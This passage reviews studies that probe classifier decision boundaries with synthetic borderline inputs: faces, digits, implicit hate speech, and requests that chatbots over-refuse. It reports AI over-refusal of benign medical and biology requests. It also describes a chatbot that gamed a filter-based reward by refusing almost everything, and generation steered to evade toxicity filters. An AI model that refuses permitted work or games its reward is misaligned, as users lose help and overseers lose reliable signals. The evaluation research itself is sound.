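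Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used a diffusion model to make 300 pictures of something between a duck and a rabbit. They did this by mixing numerical representations of the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions from 30% to 70% rabbit. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two animals. The human boundary, the proportion of rabbit at which people chose "rabbit" half the time, lay between 47% and 49%, depending on how strictly the diffusion model followed the prompt. Eight image classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier, with boundaries between 36% and 46%, and most switched more abruptly than people did.

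This gap has several possible causes. The classifiers may rely on different features than people do. The generated pictures may also have odd properties that affect classifiers and people differently, which Hu and colleagues can't rule out. The class labels may contribute too, because the classifiers have no general class for ducks. The researchers averaged the scores for "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", so a duck that resembles neither may score too low. People also differ in their judgements, so a single human boundary is an average.

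### Pairs of generated faces

In *Exploring the Lands Between*, Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024) compared people with face recognition models, the kind of classifier that unlocks a phone. Such a model calculates a distance between the faces in two pictures and classifies them as the same person if the distance is below a threshold. Dlib, the model they examined most closely, has a default threshold of 0.6.

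The researchers generated 40 base faces with StyleGAN2 and paired each with 28 images. One was an identical copy. Six came from steps of three sizes in two random directions in latent space. Three were other base faces, and nine lay a quarter, half or three quarters of the way to those faces. The researchers chose the last nine because Dlib scored them as close to the base face.

There were 1,120 pairs of faces. Each of 100 people rated 112 pairs, so every pair got ten ratings. Participants rated the similarity of the two faces from 0 to 100 and said whether they showed the same person. The table gives the percentage of "same person" answers from people and from four recognition models at their default thresholds.

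| Image paired with the base face | People | Dlib | VGG-Face | FaceNet512 | OpenFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small random step | 84 | 99 | 79 | 81 | 61 |
| Medium random step | 53 | 88 | 69 | 65 | 36 |
| Large random step | 34 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 24 |
| 25% of the way to another face | 59 | 88 | 66 | 64 | 33 |
| 50% of the way | 13 | 35 | 33 | 23 | 10 |
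| 75% of the way | 2 | 7 | 22 | 7 | 7 |
| Another base face | 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| Selected for closeness according to Dlib | 16 | 68 | 48 | 41 | 12 |

As one face gradually changes into another, people stop classifying it as the same person sooner than Dlib does, but later than OpenFace. If the percentages change steadily between the tested points, the share of "same person" answers falls to half at about 30% of the way along for people, about 43% for Dlib, and about 19% for OpenFace.

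A developer could remove much of this difference by changing the thresholds, but no threshold can correct a model that ranks pairs in the wrong order. Mecke and colleagues found signs of this problem in the pairs with the largest disagreements. Dlib tended to score different children as too similar. It scored some other pairs as too different when the faces varied in age, pose or accessories such as glasses, although people saw the same person in both. A stricter threshold would reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

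The evidence about children is weaker than the percentages in the table. It comes from visual inspection of the most extreme examples, most of which were selected to get a good score from Dlib. StyleGAN2 may also draw children less distinctly than adults. The researchers acknowledge that a generator can add its own biases, or hide a model's fault if it shares the bias. They did not ask anyone whether the faces looked realistic, so they can't tell from their data whether a fault lies in Dlib or in the pictures.

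The human answers also need to be treated with caution. LPIPS, a general measure of how alike two images look, matched people's identity judgements better than any of the four face recognition models did. Its correlation with those judgements was 0.81, compared with 0.51 to 0.77 for the models (ignoring the sign, since a larger distance means less similarity). Mecke and colleagues suggest that LPIPS could therefore approximate face recognition. But participants may have been judging partly whether the two pictures looked alike, rather than whether they showed the same person. Since the faces are synthetic, there are no real identities to check the answers against.

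Participants rarely misjudged identical copies, so careless answers were probably uncommon. They often disagreed about altered faces, and the researchers picked out the pairs that divided participants most. The researchers did not calculate how well one person's answers predict another's, so it is unclear how much of the gap between people and models reflects disagreement among people.

### Separating skin tone from hair length

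A random step in latent space can change a face's age, hair and expression at once. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) looked for directions that change one feature at a time. They studied classifiers that label faces as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial classifiers of this kind on portraits of members of parliament and found the most errors on dark-skinned women. But hair length varied with skin tone in those portraits, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair. A classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men would produce the same pattern of errors even if skin tone had no effect on it.

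To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2. Five people rated each face for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. For each feature except fakeness, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent vector. The model's weights form a direction n, and moving the latent vector along n increases the predicted feature.

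Moving along the direction for one feature usually changes other features too. Shortening the hair, for example, also made faces look more masculine. Removing the part each direction shares with the others corrects this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hair-length direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction is (1, 0). One step along the hair direction raises the hair score by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but it also raises the gender score by 0.6. Removing the shared part leaves (0, 0.8). A step along this new direction raises the hair score by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and leaves the gender score unchanged. A step about 1.6 times as long gives the original increase of 1 in the hair score.

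The researchers used the corrected directions to make 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, while the rest of the face stayed roughly the same. People then rated all 8,000 images, because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended. In one set, people saw a man in an image meant to show a woman. The researchers treated the human rating as the correct answer. They discarded images that looked fake or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713. Both rounds of rating took about 520,000 answers but only ten hours.

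The researchers tested two classifiers they had trained. On portraits of parliamentarians, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect, but the classifiers mislabelled women with short hair more often than women with longer hair. The researchers also fitted a regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an error when the others stay the same. Gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

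The two explanations call for different repairs. The original pattern suggests adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone, along with more children. The original disparity is still real for the women whom the classifiers mislabelled, since the matched-face result concerns only its cause. That result applies only to these two classifiers, because the researchers did not test commercial ones on the matched faces.

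Asking people to rate every finished image exposed some of the generator's side effects. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably explains why long hair didn't cause more errors on men. The regression could allow for this because people had rated facial hair, but nobody had rated earrings, which the generator tended to add when it changed a dark-skinned man into a woman. A classifier that associates earrings with women would make fewer errors on dark-skinned women as a result, which could hide a real effect of skin tone. The finding about skin tone is therefore less secure than the finding about hair length.

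Disagreement among raters is a smaller problem here than in the study by Mecke and colleagues. The five ratings of a feature usually fell within one or two neighbouring levels, and the researchers discarded the faces that people found ambiguous. Those faces were the closest to the human boundary, so the results show that the classifiers fail on faces that people find clear, but not where people change their answer.

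*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later used matched synthetic faces to test three public face recognition models, with 48,000 face pairs and 555,000 human ratings. All three models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. The negligible effect of skin tone on gender classifiers may therefore not hold for face recognition, where other features associated with ethnicity may matter too.

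### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Golan and colleagues don't need to assume that an altered image keeps its original label, because they search for images that two classifiers label differently. At least one of the classifiers must be wrong, and people can decide afterwards which one. For classifiers A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the researchers scored each image by

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

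where p_A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if A finds a 7 and no 3 while B finds a 3 and no 7.

The researchers compared nine digit classifiers and chose 20 such images for each of the 36 pairs of classifiers. Thirty people rated how likely each of these 720 images, and each of 100 real digits, was to contain each digit from 0 to 9. They could give all ten digits a probability of zero.

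Many of the images looked like meaningless static to people. Golan and colleagues had made the images by adjusting pixels directly, starting from noise, without a generator to keep the results realistic. Two conventional classifiers could confidently assign different digits to the same static, even though one of them had been trained partly on images without digits. Participants could answer that they saw no digit, so these images count as evidence against both classifiers.

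The classifier that best predicted people's ratings had a separate generative model for each digit, and chose the digit whose model best accounted for the image. But on the real digits alone, conventional classifiers predicted the ratings better than this generative one. A second experiment used 60 people and seven classifiers, all judging small colour photographs. The best predictor of people's ratings was a hybrid that had learned both to label images and to model what they look like.

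Golan and colleagues also measured how much people disagreed with one another. They compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's to estimate the noise ceiling, which is how well a classifier could do if it matched the typical person. Every classifier fell significantly short of it, so variation among raters can't account for the whole gap.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more realistic images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They point out that training teaches a classifier to tell objects apart, so failing on a picture with no object in it is weak evidence about where its boundaries lie. So they used a GAN to generate 1,008 images with object-like shapes, each of which was labelled differently by two of four classifiers that were among the best at resisting adversarial examples. Sixty people took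 part, and ten judged each image by choosing between the two classifiers' labels.

The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85–87% of the time. The four classifiers predicted it 49–51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Their average had to be 50%, because each choice matched one of two classifiers and not the other, but individual classifiers could have scored higher or lower. In a simulation, a classifier whose boundaries matched people's would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower as a result. None of the four came close to that, even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

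Seventeen other classifiers that played no part in creating the images give a better estimate of ordinary disagreement between classifiers and people. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. Disagreement among people therefore explains some of the mismatch but leaves a gap of 14 percentage points.

It is harder to rule out that the generator produced meaningless images, because participants had to choose one of two labels and could not say that an image showed neither. But if most images had been meaningless, people would seldom have felt sure of their answers and agreed about them. When a participant was certain, their answer matched the majority answer of the other participants about 93% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it no better than chance. Most of those images evidently contained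 something that people could recognise and the classifiers missed. Training on adversarial examples evidently doesn't align a classifier's decision boundary with the human one.

### Digits that divide people too

An image can also lie on a classifier's boundary because it is ambiguous to everyone, as some of Mimicry's digits were. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such images by using a diffusion model to generate 20,000 handwritten digits. For half of the images, one classifier gave two digits nearly equal scores; for the other half, two classifiers confidently chose different digits.

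The researchers first dealt with the generator's defects. In a preliminary experiment, people judged only whether each image in an earlier generated set was a digit. The researchers trained a network to predict these judgements and used it to guide the diffusion model and reject images that people would probably not judge to be digits. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers, so some poor images must have got through, but far fewer than without a filter.

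In the main experiment, 246 people judged which digit each image showed, giving 116,715 answers, or about six per image. They were largely unanimous on about half the images and divided on the rest. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each of those digits got at least 10%. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7, 1 and 2, or 4 and 9 succeeded, compared with fewer than 3% of those between 1 and 8, 2 and 9, or 7 and 8. The classifiers' boundaries therefore seem to run close to the human one for some pairs and far from it for others.

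This definition of success is lenient. With six answers, one person choosing the second digit is enough to pass the 10% mark, and that person may have pressed the wrong key. Carelessness was common in the original sample, from which the researchers excluded 154 of 400 recruits for getting at least four of ten check images wrong. But slips can't explain all the disagreement, because people took longer over the images that divided them, as they would if those images were difficult.

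The researchers also showed that some of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. They retrained the classifiers on everyone's responses, then again with extra weight on one person's answers. The personal versions predicted individuals' answers about 5% more accurately than the group version, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 participants.

In a follow-up, 18 people each labelled 500 images, and the researchers used each person's classifier to generate new digits that a given pair of people should read differently. The share of images on which the pair chose different intended digits rose by only about 3%. When they differed, the share of cases in which each person chose the predicted digit rose by about 12%. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the method to facial expressions, with 1,678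 generated faces and 66 participants.

Before retraining, a classifier's uncertainty poorly predicted which digits people would disagree about. For one of the five classifiers, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. After retraining on the group's answers, it was 0.74. The initial correlation may have been low partly because the researchers chose half of the images for having almost the same level of uncertainty.

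Real photographs allow a check without a generator or this kind of selection. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares eight classifiers with people on two image collections, one of everyday objects and one of facial expressions, where several people had labelled each image. Correlations between a classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. A score close to the threshold is therefore only a weak sign that people would hesitate over the same image, and a confident score doesn't guarantee that they would agree with each other.

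## Borderline text for testing toxicity filters and chatbot refusals

A photograph of a cat can change gradually into one of a dog, but text consists of discrete words, so one sentence can become another only in jumps. A classifier's score therefore jumps too. One wording might score 0.31 and the closest alternative 0.74, with no sentence in between that scores 0.5. Repeated halving can at best find two neighbouring sentences that the classifier labels differently, and it needs a sensible sequence of sentences to search. Hase and Bansal built sequences by swapping words in film reviews, but the resulting sentences were unnatural.

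Researchers often use language models to produce borderline text. These models can rewrite whole sentences fluently, and because they write one word at a time, a classifier's score can influence which word comes next. The resulting text helps researchers find a filter's false negatives (harmful content it passes) and false positives (harmless content it blocks).

### Small edits that change the correct answer

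A decision boundary in text needs a definition that doesn't depend on a smooth path. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, treat the boundary as a division of all possible inputs into labels. The local boundary around a sentence x is then the set of nearby sentences x′ with their correct labels y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d is a distance between sentences and ε is the largest distance that counts as nearby. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for d, so Gardner and colleagues rely on experts, who make small edits that change the correct label. For example, an editor can turn an argument against school uniforms into an argument for them by changing "worn" to "banned". A group of such edits to one original is called a contrast set.

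A model passes a contrast set only if it labels every sentence in it correctly. A model that labels 90% of sentences correctly, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴). Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and leading models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original test data. Writing about 1,000 edited examples took roughly a week of one person's work.

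"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" advises editors not to consult a classifier while writing, because the examples would then reflect that model's weaknesses. It also points out that a contrast set can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place but can't confirm that it is in the right place, since nobody can write every nearby sentence.

### Hateful statements without hateful words

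Toxicity detectors learn from online posts, and many posts that mention minority groups are hostile. In one widely used collection, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts. A detector trained on such data can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. It then flags harmless statements about the group and misses implicit hate speech, which demeans people without slurs or swearwords.

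Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write more balanced training data in *ToxiGen*. They showed it either harmless or implicitly hateful sentences about a group, and it produced more of the same kind. For a small part of the data, a toxicity classifier also scored possible continuations as GPT-3 wrote, and the system favoured those that the classifier was likely to get wrong. The aim was to produce hateful statements that the classifier would pass and harmless ones that it would flag.

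The dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half are labeled toxic, and 98.2% of the full set contain no profanity or slurs. The classifier helped steer the generation of 14,174 statements, or about 5% of the dataset.

Hartvigsen and colleagues had three people rate each of 792 statements. For 90.5% of the statements, most raters thought a person had written them, so the text was realistic. The labels were less reliable, because each statement's label comes from the examples in GPT-3's prompt, regardless of what GPT-3 then wrote. In a separate comparison of 250 statements, people's ratings matched the label for 95.2% of the harmless statements and 67.7% of the toxic ones when GPT-3 wrote without the classifier. With the classifier, the figures were 92.1% and 40.3%.

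Steering misled the classifier more often, on 26.4% of statements instead of 16.8%. But it often did so by making the statement less hateful, and most of the steered statements labelled toxic did not seem clearly toxic to people. Riccio and Tonella found the same problem with test generators for images.

Retraining on the data still improved two detectors, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested them on three collections of statements written by people (in one case, partly with the help of a machine) and on the part of ToxiGen that people had rated. The table shows AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen toxic statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

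| Detector | Test data | Before | Unsteered statements only | Steered only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| | ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| | DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| | ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | SocialBiasFrames | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
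| | DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| | ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Retraining on both steered and unsteered statements raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.19 on the three outside collections and by much more on ToxiGen, so the detectors had partly learned the style of GPT-3's sentences. The benefit of steering is less clear. With equal amounts of data, training on steered statements gave a higher AUC than training on unsteered ones in four of the six outside comparisons, mostly by 0.01, and an AUC 0.05 lower in one of the others. Using both kinds worked best or tied for best, but it also doubled the training data.

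Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method encourages a language model to write more toxic text, and that someone could use it to spread machine-generated hate speech. They published the code and data anyway. They argue that ignoring the danger would not remove it, and that developers need such methods to improve filters before large-scale attacks occur.

### Detectors since 2025

That defence depends on developers improving their filters, and three years later many detectors still did badly on ToxiGen. In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) compared several of these with their own detector, which reasons through written definitions of bias before it answers. The table gives percentages for ToxiGen and a second collection of implicitly toxic text.

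| Detector | Accuracy, ToxiGen | Wrongly flagged, ToxiGen | Accuracy, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on ToxiGen | 90.3 | 0.3 | 41.3 |
| BiasGuard | 73.2 | 8.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 10.3 | 54.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 60.9 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 57.1 | 7.9 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 56.2 | 0.3 | 27.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost nothing, so nearly all its errors were hateful statements it failed to flag. The detector trained on ToxiGen did very well on that dataset but got most of the second collection wrong, so training on generated borderline text does not necessarily teach a detector to recognise implicit hate elsewhere. BiasGuard was also trained partly on ToxiGen, so its result on the second collection is more impressive than its result on ToxiGen. Written rules may matter more than borderline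 examples here. When Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4o their definitions, its accuracy rose from 54% to 75% on the second collection but barely changed on ToxiGen.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. All five missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. The services often relied on words that name a group, the same weakness that ToxiGen was meant to correct.

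One of the five, Google's Perspective API, closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the API's developers retrained it without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number classified as toxic had fallen by 49%. Anyone who had located the earlier version's decision boundary would have had to locate it again.

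### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

A chatbot that answers some requests and refuses others is in effect a binary classifier. Its false positives are harmless requests it refuses, an error researchers call over-refusal. The refusal may come from the chatbot's own training or from a separate safety filter.

*XSTest* (2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. For instance, a question about how to blow up a balloon uses the same verb as one about how to blow up a building. A chatbot that reacts only to the shared wording will treat both questions alike and fail on one of them. The unsafe requests are necessary because a chatbot that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

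Several leading chatbots of the time refused many of the safe requests. XSTest attributes this to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 called the balloon question "not meaningful", while another readily answered it. Changing the general instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation altered how often it refused, but not consistently enough to fix one kind of error without risking the other.

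People wrote the XSTest requests by hand, which limits their number. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates similar requests with language models. One model writes harmful requests and rewrites each into several that sound risky but have a harmless purpose. Other models then discard any that still seem harmful. In a typical request, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The dataset has about 80,000 requests, with a harder set of about 1,000 that models refuse much more often.

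### Retraining on requests near the boundary

Most of the 80,000 requests are easy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a quicker way to find the hard ones. They recorded a model's last-layer activations after it read each request and plotted them in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters. The harmless requests that models tended to refuse often lay near the border, and some lay closer to the harmful side.

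Their method, RASS, uses this pattern to choose test requests. It calculates the average direction from harmful requests to harmless ones that models commonly refuse, then ranks new requests by how closely they follow that direction. This takes one pass through the model for each request, without generating and judging a full answer, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Pan and colleagues used RASS to build MORBench, a set of 8,400 requests in seven languages. In English, the smallest Llama 2 model refused 61% of them, compared with 6% of requests from the general pool. A DeepSeek model of similar size refused 2.1% of the MORBench requests and 1.6% of those from the general pool. Llama 2 models helped identify the commonly refused requests that guided the search, which may explain part of the difference.

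The researchers then retrained two models on 2,400 requests chosen by RASS. For each request, they taught the model to prefer GPT-4o's answer over its own. For comparison, they also retrained the models on requests picked at random from the pool. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Test set | Before | After random requests | After requests near the boundary |
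|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MORBench | 32.6 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| | OR-Bench, hard set | 76.5 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | MORBench | 25.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| | OR-Bench, hard set | 52.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

Training on requests near the boundary reduced refusals about twice as much as training on random ones, but the reductions were small. Llama 2 still refused nearly three quarters of the hard set, and differences of a point or two could come from variation between training runs. The experiment also measured refusals only on harmless requests, so a model that had become more willing to answer everything would have shown the same improvement.

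*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other repairs. One trains a model to separate similar harmful and harmless requests before safety training begins, and the other adjusts the model's internal activity as it answers. According to the paper, existing methods do little to explain why a model trained on correct labels refuses harmless requests.

### Refusals by current models

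By August 2026, the older tests had become too easy for many chatbots. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of requests from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused few requests in the classic over-refusal sets. Jordan then repeated every refused request, except those in the clearly harmful group. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of these requests on some attempts and answered them on others. For these requests, the boundary is a range in which the outcome depends partly on chance.

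A model that does well on these tests may still refuse many questions in specialised subjects. In *HealMed* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Google refused fewer than 0.5% of open-ended medical questions. But in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions from one standard medical test and 20% from another, while three other models refused at most 0.4%. On the first test, Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, so refusals hid how much it knew.

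The differences are larger in biological research. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology requests in their standard wording. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the full set, which also includes riskier requests, but one alternative framing raised its rate to 86.7%. A developer may accept many false positives in biology because a single false negative could be very harmful, so the high rate for Opus 4.7 may reflect a deliberately cautious threshold. Such caution is a less convincing justification for the jump in Nova Pro's rate when the framing changed.

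Newer model versions sometimes refuse less often. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. The rate fell from 64% for Opus 5 to 41% for Opus 5.5. Almost all of these refusals came with a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cybersecurity content.

The improvement is not uniform, though. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one version of the task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. Opus 5 never refused. The researchers could not investigate the cause, because the safety filter's refusals come without a reason.

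Most over-refusal tests would miss such a fault. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they word each request only one way, so they measure how often a model refuses but not how easily rewording a request changes the outcome. The paper tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent. If a model answers some and refuses others in a group, at least one decision is wrong, even if people disagree about which.

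Classifiers that judge requests without answering them show a similar gap between old tests and realistic use. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that are flagged, and have a maximum of 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 on XSTest but 0.68 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety filter, scored 0.84 and 0.44.

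Ferrao and colleagues also trained classifiers to write down what the user wanted before giving a label. The best of these scored 0.96 on XSTest and 0.74 on ToxicChat. In a few cases, an earlier version described a harmless purpose correctly but still labelled the request harmful, apparently because it had overfitted to suspicious words.

### When people disagree about the label

All of these error rates assume that someone knows the correct label, and that assumption is weakest near the boundary. Ferrao and colleagues selected requests from the WildGuardMix dataset whose probability of harm, according to a group of classifiers, was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then labelled them without seeing the original labels.

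When two students labelled the same request as safe or harmful, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the labels were "harmful", two students would have agreed about 78% of the time. Agreement among the ToxiGen raters was no better, at 0.46 on a related measure for several raters, and all three agreed on only 55% of statements.

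The students' labels also differed from the original ones for 27.5% of requests. They changed 15.2% of all requests from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A filter that always agreed with the students would therefore appear wrong on more than a quarter of these requests if a tester used the original labels.

Wrong labels can inflate a filter's measured false positive rate. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, and a fifth of the test requests labeled harmless are actually harmful. The filter will block 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22% of the requests labeled harmless, so its measured false positive rate will be more than four times the true one.

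Selecting requests because models refuse them raises the share that are wrongly labeled harmless. If 1% of 80,000 supposedly harmless requests are really harmful, and a model refuses all 800 of those and 1% of the other 79,200, it refuses 1,592 requests, and about half of its apparent mistakes are correct refusals. OR-Bench uses other models to remove harmful requests, but any that remain are likely to be concentrated in its hard set. Some of the refusals that Pan and colleagues tried to train away may have been justified.

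*GLiGuard* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a sample of errors made by the safety filter it describes. It reports that many apparent errors came from ambiguous or doubtful labels, and that the true false positive rate is therefore probably lower than the measured one. But the developers were judging their own filter, and they looked only at cases where it disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any case where the filter and the label were both wrong.

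Relabelling may help. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the students' labels instead of the original ones, its average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811. But the new labels are uncertain too, because most requests were labelled by only one student. The small gain does not show that the students were right in each case.

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone read carefully. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some people labelled hateful and others merely offensive. The labellers had also marked the words that justified their choice. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words marked by either person were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words, so they had evidently noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling it hate. Detectors trained on such data matched the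 majority label about 70% of the time on the disputed posts.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes disagreements between annotators caused by mistakes in following the instructions, by unclear rules and by different values. More careful checking can correct the mistakes, and a more precise rule can settle, for example, whether a polite refusal counts as safe if it still explains where to find the answer. But if annotators disagree about whether frank information on sexual behaviour is acceptable, the operator has to decide whose judgement the filter should follow.

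## Training a chatbot to avoid its filter's uncertain region

An operator who can't settle every borderline case can try to make such cases rarer. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) introduce Boundary Guidance, a method that retrains the chatbot to write fewer responses its safety filter is unsure about.

This training applies to filtered generation, in which a model writes a response and a separate filter estimates the probability t that the response is harmful. If t reaches the threshold, the user sees a refusal instead.

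### Why errors gather near the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the filter's scores are accurate, so that 5% of the responses scoring 0.05 are harmful, 45% of those scoring 0.45, and so on. The table shows what happens to 100 responses at each of four scores.

| Filter's score (t) | Decision | Errors per 100 | Expected value | Reward for passing (−t) | Distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
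| 0.05 | Pass | 5 false negatives | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | Pass | 45 false negatives | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | Block | 45 false positives | −0.45 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | Block | 5 false positives | −0.05 | −0.95 | 0.45 |

The 200 responses near the threshold account for 90 of the 100 errors. The expected values follow Ball and Haupt's model of the whole system, where t is the probability that a response is harmful. A response that passes gives the user a benefit of u but does 1 unit of harm to society if it is harmful, so it is worth u − t on average. Blocking a harmless response has a value of −λ to the user, and blocking a harmful one has a value of 0, so a blocked response is worth −λ(1 − t) on average. With u and λ both set to 1, the value falls as t approaches the threshold from below, and is lowest just after the filter starts blocking.

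A common way to train a chatbot is to reward it for low filter scores. If the chatbot rewords a response and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.55, its reward increases, even though the filter's chance of error rises from 5% to 45%. Ball and Haupt argue that such training often pushes responses towards the decision boundary.

An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) suggests that a different failure may be more common. The developers of Qwen3Guard, a safety filter, trained a small chatbot with a reward of 1 when the filter rated its output safe and 0 otherwise. In the mode without written reasoning, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Filters normally rate refusals as clearly safe, so this chatbot had moved away from the boundary by becoming useless. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, it refused 5.3% of requests. A separate model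 rated 86.5% of its responses safe, compared with 47.5% before training.

### Rewarding distance from the boundary

Boundary Guidance combines the filter's score with a helpfulness score u, which comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. The October 2025 version of the paper gives the reward as

R = u + t if t ≥ 0.5

R = u − t if t < 0.5

The reward rises with distance from the filter's decision boundary on either side. A response that the filter is sure to block can score well because the user will never see it.

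The formula rewards high scores more than low ones. Of two equally helpful responses, one scoring 0.95 gets a reward a full point higher than one scoring 0.05. Ball and Haupt say that the formula matches their expected values "up to constants", but one of the constants they dropped would have cancelled this advantage. A simpler reward, |t − 0.5|, leaves out helpfulness and is symmetric around 0.5.

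The experiments used four small chatbots, three from the Qwen2.5 family plus Gemma 2, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The filter was Meta's Llama Guard 2. The training prompts were 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote eight responses of at most 96 tokens (a few sentences). The training algorithm, GRPO, made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training adjusted about 1% as many parameters as full retraining would.

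### Changes in helpfulness and harmfulness

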